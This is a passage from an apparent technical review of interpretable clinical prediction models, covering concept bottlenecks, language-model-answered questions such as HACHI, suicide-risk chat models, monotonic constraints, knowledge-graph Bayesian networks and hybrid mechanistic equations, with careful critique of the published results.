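The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays, but lowered it by 2 to 7 percentage points on the birds. The X-ray result is less encouraging for risk prediction than it looks, because radiologists grade arthritis by looking at these same features, so the concepts nearly define the outcome. A list of ten visible signs does not define a hidden brain injury in this way.

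A user can also correct a concept score and see how the prediction changes. When Koh and colleagues replaced two of the ten X-ray scores with the true values, the error fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten replaced, the independently trained model did best because its f was trained on true values. Correcting the scores of a jointly trained model with a small λ made its predictions slightly worse, because those scores matched the real concepts poorly.

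Displaying concept scores next to a prediction does not meet this definition. *SHIFAMIND* (Sved and Lu, 2026) assigns diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries and displays scores for 160 concepts. The diagnoses come from a separate and much larger set of numbers, so a clinician who changed the displayed score for fever would not change the diagnosis. Sved and Lu chose this design because a strict bottleneck with the same text encoder reached an average F1 of 0.164 across 50 codes, compared with 0.712 for their system and 0.711 for the best black box. Some of that gap may come from crude concept labels, which a rule-based program assigned by looking for terms without a negation nearby, and from a fixed cut-off of 0.5 for every model. But the cut-off cannot explain the strict bottleneck's lower average AUC (0.699, against 0.942 for their system).

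### Letting a language model answer the questions

Koh and colleagues' method needs people to label every concept in every training example, which is slow for long clinical notes. Without training on the task, a language model can serve as g by reading a note and answering a question in plain English. Because f then learns from the language model's answers, this amounts to sequential training with a ready-made g.

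McInerney, van de Meent and colleagues (2023, *CHiLL*) tested the idea with Flan-T5, an open model that runs on a single graphics card, so a hospital can use it without sending patient data to an outside company. For tasks such as predicting death in hospital or readmission within 30 days, they asked the model whether the patient had each of ten common diagnoses. They added two questions of their own, on whether the patient had a chronic illness and whether the condition was life-threatening. A linear model fitted to the answers did about as well as one fitted to the hospital's own diagnosis codes, except on a task where the codes defined the outcome. It did better than a linear model with 100 word counts, but worse than one with 30,000 and a neural network that took the notes directly as input.

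McInerney and colleagues also checked the language model's answers. A radiologist wrote 105 questions about chest X-ray reports and marked by hand which features 50 of the reports contained. The language model's answers agreed with these labels well, though far from perfectly. The radiologist had also recorded beforehand which questions should matter for each of 12 findings. On average, a question they considered relevant to a finding had a higher weight than one they considered irrelevant about 67% of the time. In one mismatch, a sign of a collapsed lung counted against a related finding, possibly because radiologists who spot the emergency do not report the lesser problem.

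Questions can also be too close to the outcome. "Is the patient at risk of death?" would help to predict mortality, but McInerney and colleagues point out that the prediction would then depend on an unexplained answer from the language model. They recommend questions that a person can check against the record, such as whether the patient has an enlarged heart.

Language-model answers can also supplement structured data. *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) does this for ARDS, a severe form of lung failure, by adding concepts from free-text notes to those in the structured record.

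Somebody still has to choose the questions. *Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Brown, Havasi and Doshi-Velez, 2022) addresses the case where several sets of concepts predict about equally well, so an expert can pick the most sensible set with little loss of accuracy. The method generates many candidate sets, discards the inaccurate ones and presents a varied selection. In a test on vital signs from intensive care, with an artificial outcome that depended on five thresholds, it recovered four of the five.

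The team behind HACHI first automated the choice. Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, have a language model repeatedly suggest a replacement for one question in the set. The language model sees a summary of the outcomes for only part of the patients, typically half. The outcomes of the others decide whether the new question stays. In the simplest version,

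chance of accepting = the smaller of 1 and (probability of the held-back outcomes with the new question ÷ their probability with the old one)

If the held-back outcomes are 0.4 times as probable with the new question as with the current one, the program accepts the new question with probability 0.4. Occasionally accepting a worse question keeps the search from getting stuck, and the spread of questions it visits shows how uncertain the choice is. Splitting the patients matters because a language model that has seen all the outcomes could propose a question that fits them by chance, and no unseen data would be left to test it.

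Feng and colleagues tried the method, BC-LLM, on a hospital's model for predicting readmission after heart failure. The existing model used laboratory and bedside measurements and had an AUC of 0.60. Adding four questions about the notes raised the AUC to 0.64 on 500 new patients, but the gain is uncertain because the confidence interval (0.58 to 0.70) includes 0.60. Four clinicians rated the questions' relevance at 2.5 out of 3 on average, compared with 2.1 or less for inputs from other methods. They especially liked questions about topics the structured record rarely covers, such as substance dependence.

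Feng and colleagues prefer plain yes/no answers, or "hard" concepts, to graded "soft" scores. For example, when asked whether a bird with a blue breast has a grey breast, a person would answer 0, but a soft score might be 0.2, which gives the prediction step information beyond the answer to the question. Hard concepts can make predictions less accurate, at least with a weaker language model. The AUC of McInerney and colleagues' models fell by 0.02 to 0.09 when a plain yes or no replaced the probability of a "yes".

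### How HACHI builds a model

HACHI simplifies BC-LLM, runs two to three times as fast and puts people around it. The automatic part has four steps:

1. A language model reads each patient's notes and lists short phrases that describe the patient, along with synonyms and broader terms.
2. A regression finds the phrases that best predict the outcome. The language model reads that list and writes a fixed number of yes/no questions, five for head injuries.
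3. The language model answers every question for every patient, and a logistic regression turns the answers into a risk. The regression has a lasso penalty, which pulls weights towards zero to limit overfitting.
4. The program removes one question, looks for phrases that predict what the remaining questions miss, and has the language model write and answer several candidates. If the best candidate gives a higher AUC than the old question on patients set aside for the purpose, it takes the old question's place. The program then moves on to the next question.

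The search is greedy: it always takes the best available option and never accepts a temporary loss. The instructions forbid vague questions, questions that join two conditions, and questions whose answer would be yes for nearly every note.

Clinicians and data scientists then review the questions, the weights, the language model's answers and the patients whose risk the model got wrong. They can rewrite the instructions, remove patients, change the selection rule or add tools before running everything again. Feng and colleagues report that a review took one to two hours.

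HACHI's experts respond to a model already trained on the outcomes, whereas in the procedure for scoring constructs, researchers freeze the questions before they look at outcomes. Seeing the trained model lets the experts catch faults that nobody would have predicted, but it also makes an untouched test set more important.

### Four rounds on children's head injuries

The head-injury team consisted of a children's emergency doctor, a data analyst and three data scientists. The 800 children in their data, half of whom had a brain injury, came from the Oakland and Mission Bay campuses of one children's hospital. The weights below are for the five questions from each round.

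| Round | Change | Questions and weights | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Default instructions | Lost consciousness 2.70; brain bleed 1.74; neurological event 1.58; note mentions Glasgow Coma Scale 1.23; seizure-free 1.10 | 0.92 (0.88 on cleaned data) |
| 2 | Questions must describe the patient; children with known results removed | Lost consciousness 3.46; normal Glasgow score and aged 2 or over 1.50; convulsions 1.04; altered mental state 0.82; cranial nerves working normally −0.65 | 0.90 |
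| 3 | Signs of weights must match clinical expectation | Lost consciousness 4.34; history of mild brain injury 1.41; swelling at the back of the head 1.21; vision changes 1.07; intact memory −0.53 | 0.90 |
| 4 | Both campuses count equally | Lost consciousness 1.58; altered mental state 0.73; headache 0.25; head trauma 0.08; walks normally −0.22 | 0.91 |

The questions were part of the reason for the surprising first AUC. Doctors usually learn of a brain bleed from the scan that the model is supposed to help them decide on. About half of the children whose notes mentioned a bleed had come from another emergency department with a diagnosis or scan result already in hand. For others, staff had written the result into notes with an earlier time stamp. This is target leakage, and anyone reading the five questions could spot it. The Glasgow Coma Scale question had a related fault. The scale measures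 how awake and responsive a patient is, but the question asked only whether the note mentioned it, so the model was using the doctor's writing habits.

The team removed the affected children, which left 304 with injuries. On the cleaned data, the first model's AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.88, so Round 2's 0.90 was a small improvement. In the January 2026 preprint, Feng and colleagues had described Round 2's result as a small drop because they compared it with the uncorrected figure.

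Round 2 produced a weight with the wrong sign. In the model, a normal Glasgow score in a child aged two or over multiplied the odds of a brain injury by about 4.5. The weight may still have reflected which doctors record the score. The question also combined two conditions, which the instructions forbade. In Round 3, the program could accept a question only if its weight had the expected sign. The language model supplied the expected sign, so the constraint is only as good as that model's medical knowledge.

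The third model looked sensible, and its AUC stayed at 0.90. But the AUC was 0.93 at the Oakland campus and only 0.71 at Mission Bay. Oakland supplied three times as many children and is a trauma centre that receives the more serious cases. Loss of consciousness separated injured from uninjured children well there, but not at Mission Bay. The model multiplied the odds of injury by 77 if a child had lost consciousness. After the team gave the campuses equal weight, that factor fell to 4.9, and the AUCs were 0.93 at Oakland and 0.86 at Mission Bay.

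One of the final five questions, whether the note mentions head trauma, adds little to the prediction. The answer is yes for 95% of the children, and a yes multiplies the odds by just 1.08. The exceptions are children with a suspected but unwitnessed injury, such as an abandoned child. The other four questions are clinically plausible, but so are other sets. The questions from rounds 2, 3 and 4 have little in common beyond loss of consciousness, yet their AUCs are nearly identical, as expected from Brown and colleagues' argument. The final five are therefore not necessarily the signs that matter most.

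### How strong the head-injury comparison is

The preprint's sensitivities and specificities are consistent with an evaluation group of 138 injured and 187 uninjured children. In a group that size, an AUC of 0.90 has a margin of error of roughly ±0.04. The steps from 0.88 to 0.91 are smaller than that, although comparing models on the same children makes the differences somewhat more certain than the margin suggests. Mission Bay would account for only about 80 of the children, so its AUC could easily be off by 0.1. The preprint reported an AUC of 0.80 there for the final model, rather than 0.86, with the same five questions and weights.

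The team also introduced the reweighting in response to the poor evaluation result at Mission Bay, and the better result that followed appears to come from the same children. Some of the improvement may be real, but measuring how much would require testing on children from a later period or another hospital. Feng and colleagues report no such test for head injuries.

They compared the final model with PECARN and with a list of risk factors from OpenEvidence, a medical search tool. The list stands in for an expert who suggests inputs once and never revises them. They also used the language model to find PECARN's signs in the notes. The AUCs were 0.91 for HACHI, 0.85 for the list and 0.75 for PECARN. The preprint's 0.88 for the list came from a longer list that also included factors once considered for PECARN. The table gives the published percentages, taken at a sensitivity near 90%, as numbers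 of children.

| Model | Injured children found, of 138 | Uninjured children cleared, of 187 |
|---|---|---|
| HACHI, Round 4 | 125 | 151 |
| One-off list | 126 | 120 |
| PECARN, from notes | 130 | 104 |

PECARN's AUC of 0.75 equals the average of its sensitivity (94.2%) and specificity (55.6%), as it would for any rule with only two possible outputs, so the comparison seems to leave out PECARN's middle category. If HACHI's output were also reduced to yes or no at the threshold in the table, its AUC would be 0.86, and its lead over PECARN would shrink from 0.16 to 0.11.

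Two other choices worked against PECARN. Its developers designed it to detect only clinically important injuries, whereas the HACHI team counted any child with one of a list of brain-injury codes. PECARN's signs also came from notes, where a sign that the doctor checked but did not write down looks like an absent one. In Holmes and colleagues' study, where doctors assessed older children directly, PECARN found 98.8% of the important injuries. Feng and colleagues cite a study of abdominal injuries for the PECARN signs, probably by mistake, so it is not entirely clear which signs the language model looked for.

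The sample may favour HACHI's questions. For children who had a scan, the team kept only the triage and nursing notes written before it. Notes for children without a scan had no cut-off, so they could include a nurse's remark just before discharge that the child was walking normally. This could explain some of the weight on normal gait. The outcome codes raise a similar doubt about loss of consciousness. One code, S06.9, covers unspecified injuries inside the skull, and its subdivisions record how long the patient was unconscious, so some children may count as injured partly because they blacked out.

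In an ordinary emergency department, a far smaller share of children are injured than in this sample. If 100 of 10,000 children had an injury and the rates in the table held, HACHI would raise about 2,500 fewer false alarms than PECARN and miss about four more injured children. PECARN is designed to make missed injuries very rare, so a tool that misses 9% of injuries could not replace it. The confidence intervals are also wide, and the one for HACHI's specificity runs from 55% to 88%.

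### Kidney injury after surgery

Feng and colleagues also tested HACHI on acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that follows between 2% and 25% of operations. They took 800 patients who developed it within seven days of general surgery and 800 who did not, and used HACHI to find ten questions from the anaesthetist's preoperative notes. They also assembled a second group of patients from a later period, April to December 2024, which makes this the better of the two tests.

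| Model | AUC, 2016 to March 2024 | AUC, April to December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| HACHI, Round 1 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| HACHI, Round 2 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| HACHI, Round 3 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| One-off list (30 questions) | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Kheterpal score | 0.64 to 0.66 | 0.67 |

HACHI's first attempt did worse than the Kheterpal score, the best-known readable model for this problem, because the default instructions mentioned only the patient's characteristics. The anaesthetist on the team knew that the type of operation often matters more. Once the instructions covered the type of operation, HACHI found that exploratory abdominal surgery raised the risk and minimally invasive surgery lowered it, and the AUC rose by 0.10 in the first group and 0.16 in the later one. This is the clearest evidence in the study that an expert's comment improved a model.

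For Round 3 the team asked for more precise questions. For instance, "high-risk surgery" became major or high-risk surgery, with examples such as an expected blood loss of more than 500 millilitres. Feng and colleagues attribute the rise from 0.70 to 0.73 to this precision, but on the later patients the AUC fell from 0.77 to 0.76. Precise wording may still be worthwhile because it makes two clinicians more likely to give the same answer. The team also encouraged questions about medication, but none were among the final ten.

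At high sensitivity, HACHI's advantage over the one-off list nearly disappears. In the earlier period, HACHI identified 92% of the patients who developed kidney injury and correctly ruled out 31% of those who did not, compared with 91% and 27% for the list.

### Wrong answers, and answers from the bedside

Feng and colleagues do not report how often the language model answered questions wrongly in either study. They cite earlier research in which GPT models extracted medical facts accurately, and their web interface lets experts check individual answers. The kidney study gives some indirect evidence that the answers were accurate, since the Kheterpal score did about as well with answers from notes (0.65 to 0.66) as with data from the structured record (0.64). The head-injury study has no similar comparison.

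Language model errors can distort a formula's weights as well as reduce its accuracy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of injured children and 20% of uninjured children had blacked out. A blackout would multiply the odds of injury by 6. If the language model gave the wrong answer for one child in ten in both groups, the recorded figures would be 58% and 26%, and the multiplier would fall to 3.9. A clinician reading the formula would underestimate the importance of a blackout and could not detect the error from the formula alone.

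The form of the answers is also somewhat unclear. Feng and colleagues describe their concepts as strictly yes or no, but their preprint includes example instructions for the language model to give a probability from 0 to 1. If the regression used those probabilities directly, its inputs were graded rather than yes or no.

Feng and colleagues suggest that clinicians could answer the five questions themselves at the bedside, without a language model. That would make the tool simple and cheap, but the weights come from a language model's reading of notes. In that reading, a "no" to the question about normal gait can mean that the child walked abnormally or that nobody wrote anything about walking, whereas at the bedside it means only the first. This is the reverse of the mismatch in independent training. Koh and colleagues' X-ray results suggest that it matters, because the sequentially trained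 model, when given true values for all ten concepts, did worse than the one that had learned from true values. A fair trial of HACHI's formula would have clinicians record the answers before the scan and would refit the weights if necessary.

The studies also don't estimate how much accuracy is lost by keeping the model readable. Feng and colleagues tried nonlinear models on the head-injury and kidney data, and they did no better than the weighted sum. This suggests that a simple f is good enough, but it does not test the bottleneck itself, because no black-box model was given the complete notes. In McInerney and colleagues' experiments, a neural network given the complete notes was more accurate than the model built from questions.

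## Building theory into training, constraints and equations

A neural network that takes in a whole document can use details that no list of questions covers, but theory then has to be added somewhere other than the inputs. Researchers have built it into the training process, rules that the finished model must obey, the model's structure, and equations. Each option gives readers something different to inspect, often less than the paper's title suggests.

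### Practising on a theory before predicting

SR-BERT, the crisis-chat model mentioned earlier, uses theory as a training exercise. Grimland, Benatov and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting suicide risk in real-time crisis hotline chats*, trained it on 17,564 chats from Sahar, an Israeli online helpline. (The paper also gives the total as 17,654, but the subgroups in their later paper on the same chats add up to 17,564.) Sahar's volunteers had labelled 3,097 of the chats as containing suicidal thoughts. Three psychologists relabelled 600 chats without seeing the volunteers' labels, and the two sets agreed fairly well (kappa 0.73, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

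The team wrote a lexicon, a set of phrase lists for 20 risk factors such as hopelessness, loneliness and self-harm. They took phrases from theories of suicide and from standard questionnaires, then added wording they found in 200 chats labelled as suicidal. Some phrases count against a factor. "I feel people care for me", for example, counts against thwarted belongingness.

Before SR-BERT trained on the suicide labels, it went through pretraining, a stage of exercises that teach a network general features of its material, such as the order of messages in a conversation. Grimland and colleagues added an exercise in which the network had to predict a chat's lexicon scores, condensed into five numbers. To do this well, the network has to represent something like hopelessness or isolation in its internal numbers, but it does not have to use that representation when it later predicts suicide risk.

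| Model | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicon scores with XGBoost | 0.765 | 55.1% | 67.2% |
| Earlier Hebrew language model | 0.913 | 60.4% | 70.9% |
| SR-BERT without the theory exercise | 0.921 | 72.9% | 68.4% |
| SR-BERT with the theory exercise | 0.921 | 78.3% | 68.9% |

The test set was 15% of the chats, so it contained about 465 suicidal ones. The theory exercise therefore helped SR-BERT find about 25 more of them, with about eight more false alarms. Lowering the threshold to find that many would normally cause more false alarms, so the exercise seems to have improved the ranking near the threshold even though the AUC stayed the same. Grimland and colleagues found a statistically significant difference between the versions with and without the exercise. But the gain is modest and comes from a single test set, and two training runs of the same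 network can differ a little. They emphasise a larger gain of 17.9 percentage points in sensitivity, but that is the gain over the earlier language model, and 12.5 of those points came before they added the theory exercise.

The lexicon's AUC of 0.765 is surprisingly low. With the same sensitivity and positive predictive value, even a model that only answered yes or no would have an AUC of about 0.75, and one that ranks patients by degree of risk should do clearly better. In *Explainable AI for suicide risk detection*, a follow-up on the same chats, Grimland, Liberman and colleagues (2025) fitted a plain logistic regression to the lexicon scores and got an AUC of 0.847 on held-out chats. The two studies may have calculated the AUC differently. If the later figure is the better one, a fully interpretable model's AUC is about 0.07 lower than SR-BERT's here, rather than 0.16 lower.

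### Odds ratios from a second model

The 2024 paper's subtitle refers to exploring the black box, but its explanation comes from a separate logistic regression that relates one lexicon factor at a time to the volunteers' label, adjusting for age and sex. The regression does not involve SR-BERT, so its results would be the same even if SR-BERT based its predictions entirely on message length.

The regression gives odds ratios, the factors by which the odds of a suicidal label multiply when a score rises by one. The ratio was 2.08 for hopelessness, 1.72 for a history of suicide attempts, 1.45 for self-harm, 1.35 for thwarted belongingness and 1.06 for depressive symptoms. Perceived burdensomeness, the part of the interpersonal theory best supported for suicidal thoughts, is in the lexicon but missing from the published list of ratios.

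These ratios are easy to read, but some are hard to interpret. The phrases under "past suicidal history" include "kill myself" and "commit suicide", and the volunteers labelled a chat as suicidal when the caller talked about wanting to die, so that odds ratio partly reflects how the outcome was defined. The size of the ratios is also a poor guide to importance. At least in the follow-up, each score is based on how often a chat contains phrases from one list, and the lists range from 20 phrases to more than 400. If an increase of one means one more phrase, a caller who uses ten depressive phrases has odds about 1.8 times as high as one who uses none (1.06 to the tenth power). Grimland and colleagues may be right that hopelessness matters far more than depression, but these ratios can't establish it.

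The 2025 study is more open because its regression makes the predictions. The lexicon, scores and weights fully determine each prediction, and a reader can inspect all of them. Alongside its AUC, the model has a sensitivity of 48.4% at the chosen threshold, so it misses about half of the suicidal chats.

The follow-up is less convincing on differences between men and women. Grimland and colleagues describe thwarted belongingness as more salient in men, with an odds ratio of 1.12 against 1.06 in women, but the confidence intervals (1.03 to 1.22 and 1.01 to 1.11) overlap heavily and they did not test the difference. Loneliness was significant only in women, but the study had fewer than half as many chats from men, so a similar effect in men would be harder to detect. The two papers also differ on timing. In the first, hopelessness had its highest odds ratio, 2.73, in the opening fifth of the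 chat, whereas in the second, most odds ratios rose as the chat went on.

### Why bullying appears to lower the risk

In the 2024 regression, the odds ratio for suicidal thoughts was 0.81 for mentions of bullying and 0.79 for mentions of being LGBTQ. Both seem to reduce the risk, although Grimland and colleagues cite earlier research that found the opposite. The results probably differ because everyone in the regression data had contacted a helpline.

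Suppose that in an invented population, bullying doubles the share of people with suicidal thoughts, and one in ten people with such thoughts contacts the helpline, whether or not they are bullied. People without such thoughts contact it less often, but bullying gives them an extra reason to do so.

| | Bullied | Not bullied |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| With suicidal thoughts | 400 (4%) | 1,800 (2%) |
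| Callers with suicidal thoughts | 40 | 180 |
| Callers without suicidal thoughts | 240 (2.5% of 9,600) | 882 (1% of 88,200) |
| Share of callers with suicidal thoughts | 14.3% | 16.9% |

Among callers, the odds ratio for bullying is 0.82, close to the published figure, although bullying doubles the risk in the population. Many bullied callers want to talk about the bullying, which lowers the proportion of bullied callers who are suicidal. The follow-up gives essentially this explanation. The labels may also contribute, because volunteers recorded the main concerns of each chat and might have missed a passing remark about suicide in a long conversation about school.

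In the first paper, Grimland and colleagues suggested instead that most bullied people and most LGBTQ people are not at risk of suicide. Comparing callers with one another cannot support a claim about people who never called. The weight below 1 is legitimate for sorting Sahar's chats, but a school that used the same formula to screen pupils would lower the score of every child who reported bullying.

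### Requiring risk to rise

A monotonic constraint can keep such a weight out of a model by requiring that predicted risk never fall when one input gets worse and everything else stays the same. HACHI's requirement that every weight have the expected sign is a simple case. Flexible models need more than a sign requirement because their curves can both rise and fall.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cancer returns in 30% of 100 patients who had one tumour, 45% of 60 patients who had two or three, and 35% of 40 patients who had four or more. An unconstrained model would give patients with four or more tumours a lower risk than those with two or three, though the difference is probably due to chance in a small group. A constrained model must not let risk fall as the number of tumours rises, so it fits the data best by giving both groups the same risk. Together they had 27 + 14 = 41 recurrences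 among 100 patients, so the fitted risks become 30%, 41% and 41%. Models made of decision trees enforce this constraint by rejecting any split that would give a lower risk to the side with more tumours.

Abbas, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk*, applied constraints to a risk model for bladder cancer that had not yet grown into the muscle. The data covered 435 patients from BOXIT, a British trial, of whom 153 had a recurrence. The researchers trained XGBoost on 18 inputs and tested it by moving one input at a time to the next worse value. The predicted risk fell in 90.2% of cases when they added carcinoma in situ, a flat and aggressive form of the disease, and in 74.3% when they raised the tumour's stage.

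The model had learned what was in the data. The cancer came back in 45.1% of the 204 patients at the earliest stage, 28.4% of the 183 at the next stage and 18.8% of the 48 whose stage was carcinoma in situ. Abbas and colleagues think that doctors treated advanced disease more intensively and so prevented recurrences, but the trial has no measure of treatment intensity independent enough of severity to check this. Treatment cannot explain all of the reversals. The trial's figures for the number of tumours agree with clinical teaching, yet the model's predicted risk still fell in 19.7% of the cases where the researchers increased that number. This looks like a flexible model fitting noise. Abbas and colleagues calculate that a model with 18 inputs needs 1,454 patients.

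Logistic regression, though readable, was no safer. It gave carcinoma in situ a negative weight in all 50 rounds of testing, but anyone who looks at the weights can see the problem.

Abbas and colleagues then constrained the direction of effect for seven inputs to match established European risk tables. This necessarily removed the reversals, and the AUC was 0.723, compared with 0.718 without constraints. With so few patients, the difference is not evidence that the constraints improved discrimination, but there is also no sign that they reduced it.

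Despite the fix promised in the paper's title, the constrained model did not learn that a worse stage means a higher risk. Stage, grade and carcinoma in situ dropped to 17th, 15th and 18th in importance out of 18 inputs. A constraint can stop a model from using a pattern, but it can't supply the opposite pattern when the data contain no trace of it. If stage were the only input, for example, a constraint would merge all three stage groups, because the recurrence rate fell from each group to the next, and every patient would get the average risk of 35.2%.

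The authors defend this result by arguing that a protective effect caused by treatment would not carry over to a clinic that treats patients differently. That is a good reason if the model will be used in such clinics. In a clinic that treats patients exactly as the trial did, the lower recurrence rate at later stages is real, and ignoring it could make predictions worse. The same choice arises with bullying, where a constraint would suit a school's screening tool but would discard useful information on the helpline.

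The hundreds of trees in a constrained XGBoost model are unreadable, but a reader can check the list of directions set for its inputs and rely on it completely. Each direction is guaranteed only when that input changes and the others stay fixed. An unconstrained input closely related to stage could still give patients with advanced disease a lower average predicted risk. Abbas and colleagues removed combined scores that included stage for this reason.

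Constraints can make a model's predictions worse. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025) measured their effect on five public datasets about loan defaults and bankruptcy, using three tree-based programs. The loss in ranking ability was usually small, and close to zero on larger datasets with few inputs. On a complex dataset of Polish bankruptcies, where constraints covered many inputs, both ranking and calibration became materially worse. A hospital record with hundreds of inputs may be more like the Polish data than the bladder trial.

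### Letting a knowledge graph set the layout

A knowledge graph can fix how all of a model's inputs connect, whereas a constraint fixes only the direction of a single input's effect. Nzomo and Moodley (2025), in *Integrating Knowledge Graphs and Bayesian Networks*, used a graph this way to predict atrial fibrillation, the most common heart rhythm disorder. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a table for each variable that gives its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables pointing to it. It can still produce an answer when some values are missing, because it averages over the possibilities.

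Their graph links 16 risk factors to the disease and records the publications that support each link. The factors belong to five categories: body measurements, other illnesses, demographics, heart tracings and lifestyle. In the network, every factor points to its category and the categories point to the disease. A category's level comes from a weighted sum:

category risk = sum of (weight of factor × risk for the patient's value of that factor)

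Two cut-offs then turn the sum into low, medium or high. In the version built purely from knowledge, Nzomo and Moodley set the weights by hand and took the risks from published studies. One study found that men have 1.84 times the hazard of women, so the risks, scaled to add up to 1, are 0.65 for men and 0.35 for women. The hybrid keeps the same diagram but calculates both the weights and the risks from hospital data. A third network learned both its arrows and its numbers from the data.

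They tested all three on about 450 patients from a Boston hospital's records, half of whom had the disease.

| Network | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge only | 0.74 | 41.3% | 67.7% |
| Data only | 0.84 | 83.0% | 75.8% |
| Hybrid | 0.80 | 87.0% | 71.1% |

The data-only network ranked patients best. The hybrid was more sensitive, finding about nine more patients and raising about 20 more false alarms. The data-only network could probably have done the same with a lower threshold.

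Nzomo and Moodley prefer the hybrid because clinicians can defend it. Every arrow in the hybrid has a published reason, whereas the learned network had arrows that made no medical sense. However, an arrow from disease to age need not make the predictions wrong, because different sets of arrows can describe exactly the same probabilities. Nzomo and Moodley also say that the learned network was overfitted to the Boston data and would not generalise well, but they did not test any of the networks at another hospital. On the held-back patients, the learned network's AUC was 0.04 higher than the hybrid's.

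The diagram makes mistakes easier to find. In the knowledge-only network, Nzomo and Moodley give smoking a weight of 0.8 and alcohol misuse 0.2, but they justify this by stating that heavy drinking has the stronger effect. Either the weights or the explanation must be the wrong way round. Suppose a smoker who does not misuse alcohol has a risk of 0.6 for the smoking factor and 0.3 for the alcohol factor. The lifestyle sum is 0.54 with the printed weights and 0.36 with the weights swapped, which could easily fall in a lower category.

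The supporting publications justify less of the hybrid's predictions than they seem to. A paper might support the claim that high blood pressure raises the risk, but the strength of the effect comes from the Boston patients. The final probability also depends on how the researchers built the sample. In their example, the network predicts a 64% risk of atrial fibrillation for a 78-year-old woman with high blood pressure and a history of alcohol misuse. Half of the patients in the sample had atrial fibrillation, compared with 9% in the full hospital database. If 9% were the right starting point for her, the same evidence would give a risk of about 15%.

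Medical knowledge can also be added to a model in a form that nobody can interpret. Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026), in *NEURON*, predicted deaths among intensive care patients with acute heart failure, using 18 ordinary measurements and SNOMED CT, a large international catalogue of medical terms. An algorithm converted each term's position in the catalogue into a list of numbers, and each admission received 32 such numbers along with counts of broad categories. Adding these features raised the AUC from 0.74–0.77 to 0.84–0.88, depending on the type of model. The category counts have names, but none of the 32 numbers has a meaning that a doctor could check. Part of the gain may also be an artefact, because hospitals often assign diagnosis codes after discharge. If the terms came from such codes, the models used information that was not available on the first day.

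### Equations with a learned correction

Some physiology is understood well enough to write as a differential equation, which gives the rate at which a quantity changes. The simplest equation for the concentration C of a drug in the blood is

dC/dt = −k × C + u(t) / V

Here u(t) is the rate at which the drug enters the body, V is the volume in which it spreads, and k is the rate at which the body removes it. If a patient receives 100 milligrams at once, V is 10 litres and k is 0.2 per hour, the concentration starts at 10 milligrams per litre and falls to 10 × e^(−0.2 × 5) ≈ 3.7 milligrams per litre after five hours. Doctors can compare V and k with what they know of the patient. For many drugs, an unusually low k suggests that the kidneys or liver are working poorly.

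Real bodies are more complicated than this, so a hybrid adds a correction f, usually a neural network that learns whatever the equation misses:

dC/dt = −k × C + u(t) / V + f(C, patient)

The correction can damage the meaning of k. Suppose that blood samples show a concentration of 2.2 after five hours, which corresponds to a total removal rate of 0.3 per hour. All of these models fit the samples equally well:

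| k | Correction f | Total removal rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.20 | −0.10 × C | 0.30 |
| 0.05 | −0.25 × C | 0.30 |

The data can't distinguish between the three, so training may end up with any of them. A doctor who saw k = 0.05 might suspect kidney failure in a patient who clears the drug normally. V keeps its meaning here, because the jump in concentration right after the injection depends only on the dose and V. It would lose that meaning if the correction could also change the effect of a dose, and data without any doses couldn't determine V at all.

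In *Structured Hybrid Mechanistic Models for Robust Estimation of Time-Dependent Intervention Outcomes*, Meir, Linial and colleagues (2026) applied a model of this kind to the anaesthetic propofol, with one correction for what the body does without treatment and another for the drug's effect. They warn that the learned part of a hybrid can dominate until the equation no longer affects the predictions. To prevent this when the parameters are unknown, they first use the plain equation to simulate many curves with known parameters. They train a network to recover the parameters from these curves, freeze it, and then train the corrections on real observations. The parameters therefore keep the meaning they have in the plain equation, and a reader can examine the corrections separately to see where the equation is inaccurate. A common alternative is to penalise the size of f, so that the model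 uses the equation as far as possible.

Meir and colleagues tested the approach on a pendulum, where they needed the simulation step, and on propofol injections, where they already had the patient characteristics that the equations require. The hybrid predicted better than either the equations or a neural network alone. Its advantage was largest for cases unlike the training data, such as patients with unusual characteristics. This makes sense because a neural network has little basis for its predictions where it has no data, while a roughly correct equation still gives a roughly correct answer.

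They assume that doses are fixed in advance and do not depend on how the patient responds, an assumption that is hard to meet in an operating theatre because anaesthetists adjust doses all the time. The model also predicts a concentration rather than a probability of harm, so a clinical risk model would need a further step to convert concentration into risk.

Equations can also run outside the learned model. *PhysioSeq2Seq* (2026), which forecasts blood glucose in type 1 diabetes, runs physiological equations first and feeds their results to a neural network. The network cannot change the equations, so the simulated quantities keep their meaning, but nobody can interpret how the network combines them.

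Some models called "hybrid" connect theory and prediction much more loosely. In *A hybrid ML-PBPK digital twin framework for clinically interpretable readmission risk*, Ahmed and Syed Masood (2026) trained XGBoost on about 100,000 hospital stays to predict whether people with diabetes would return to hospital within 30 days, and obtained an AUC of 0.68. They separately simulated how much of a drug would build up in patients with poor kidney or liver function, and presented the two results side by side. The simulated exposure does not affect the predicted risk, so it cannot explain why a patient's predicted risk is high.

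### A tree of clinical modules

Nobody has an equation for death in intensive care, but doctors know which organs tend to fail together. A group in Aachen used this knowledge to lay out a model. Samadi, Guzman-Maldonado and colleagues (2024), in *A hybrid modeling framework for generalizable and interpretable predictions of ICU mortality*, studied patients with influenza or pneumonia who needed mechanical ventilation. The inputs are 12 yes/no answers about whether the patient's record contains certain groups of diagnosis codes. The answers go to five modules:

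- **Kidney failure:** sepsis and renal failure.
- **Infection:** liver disease, other bacterial diseases, fungal infections, and diseases of the urinary and genital organs.
- **Liver failure:** liver failure alone.
- **Mental disorders:** two groups of psychiatric codes, one of which includes delirium.
- **Lung failure:** acute respiratory distress syndrome, other diseases of the lung tissue, and nerve damage.

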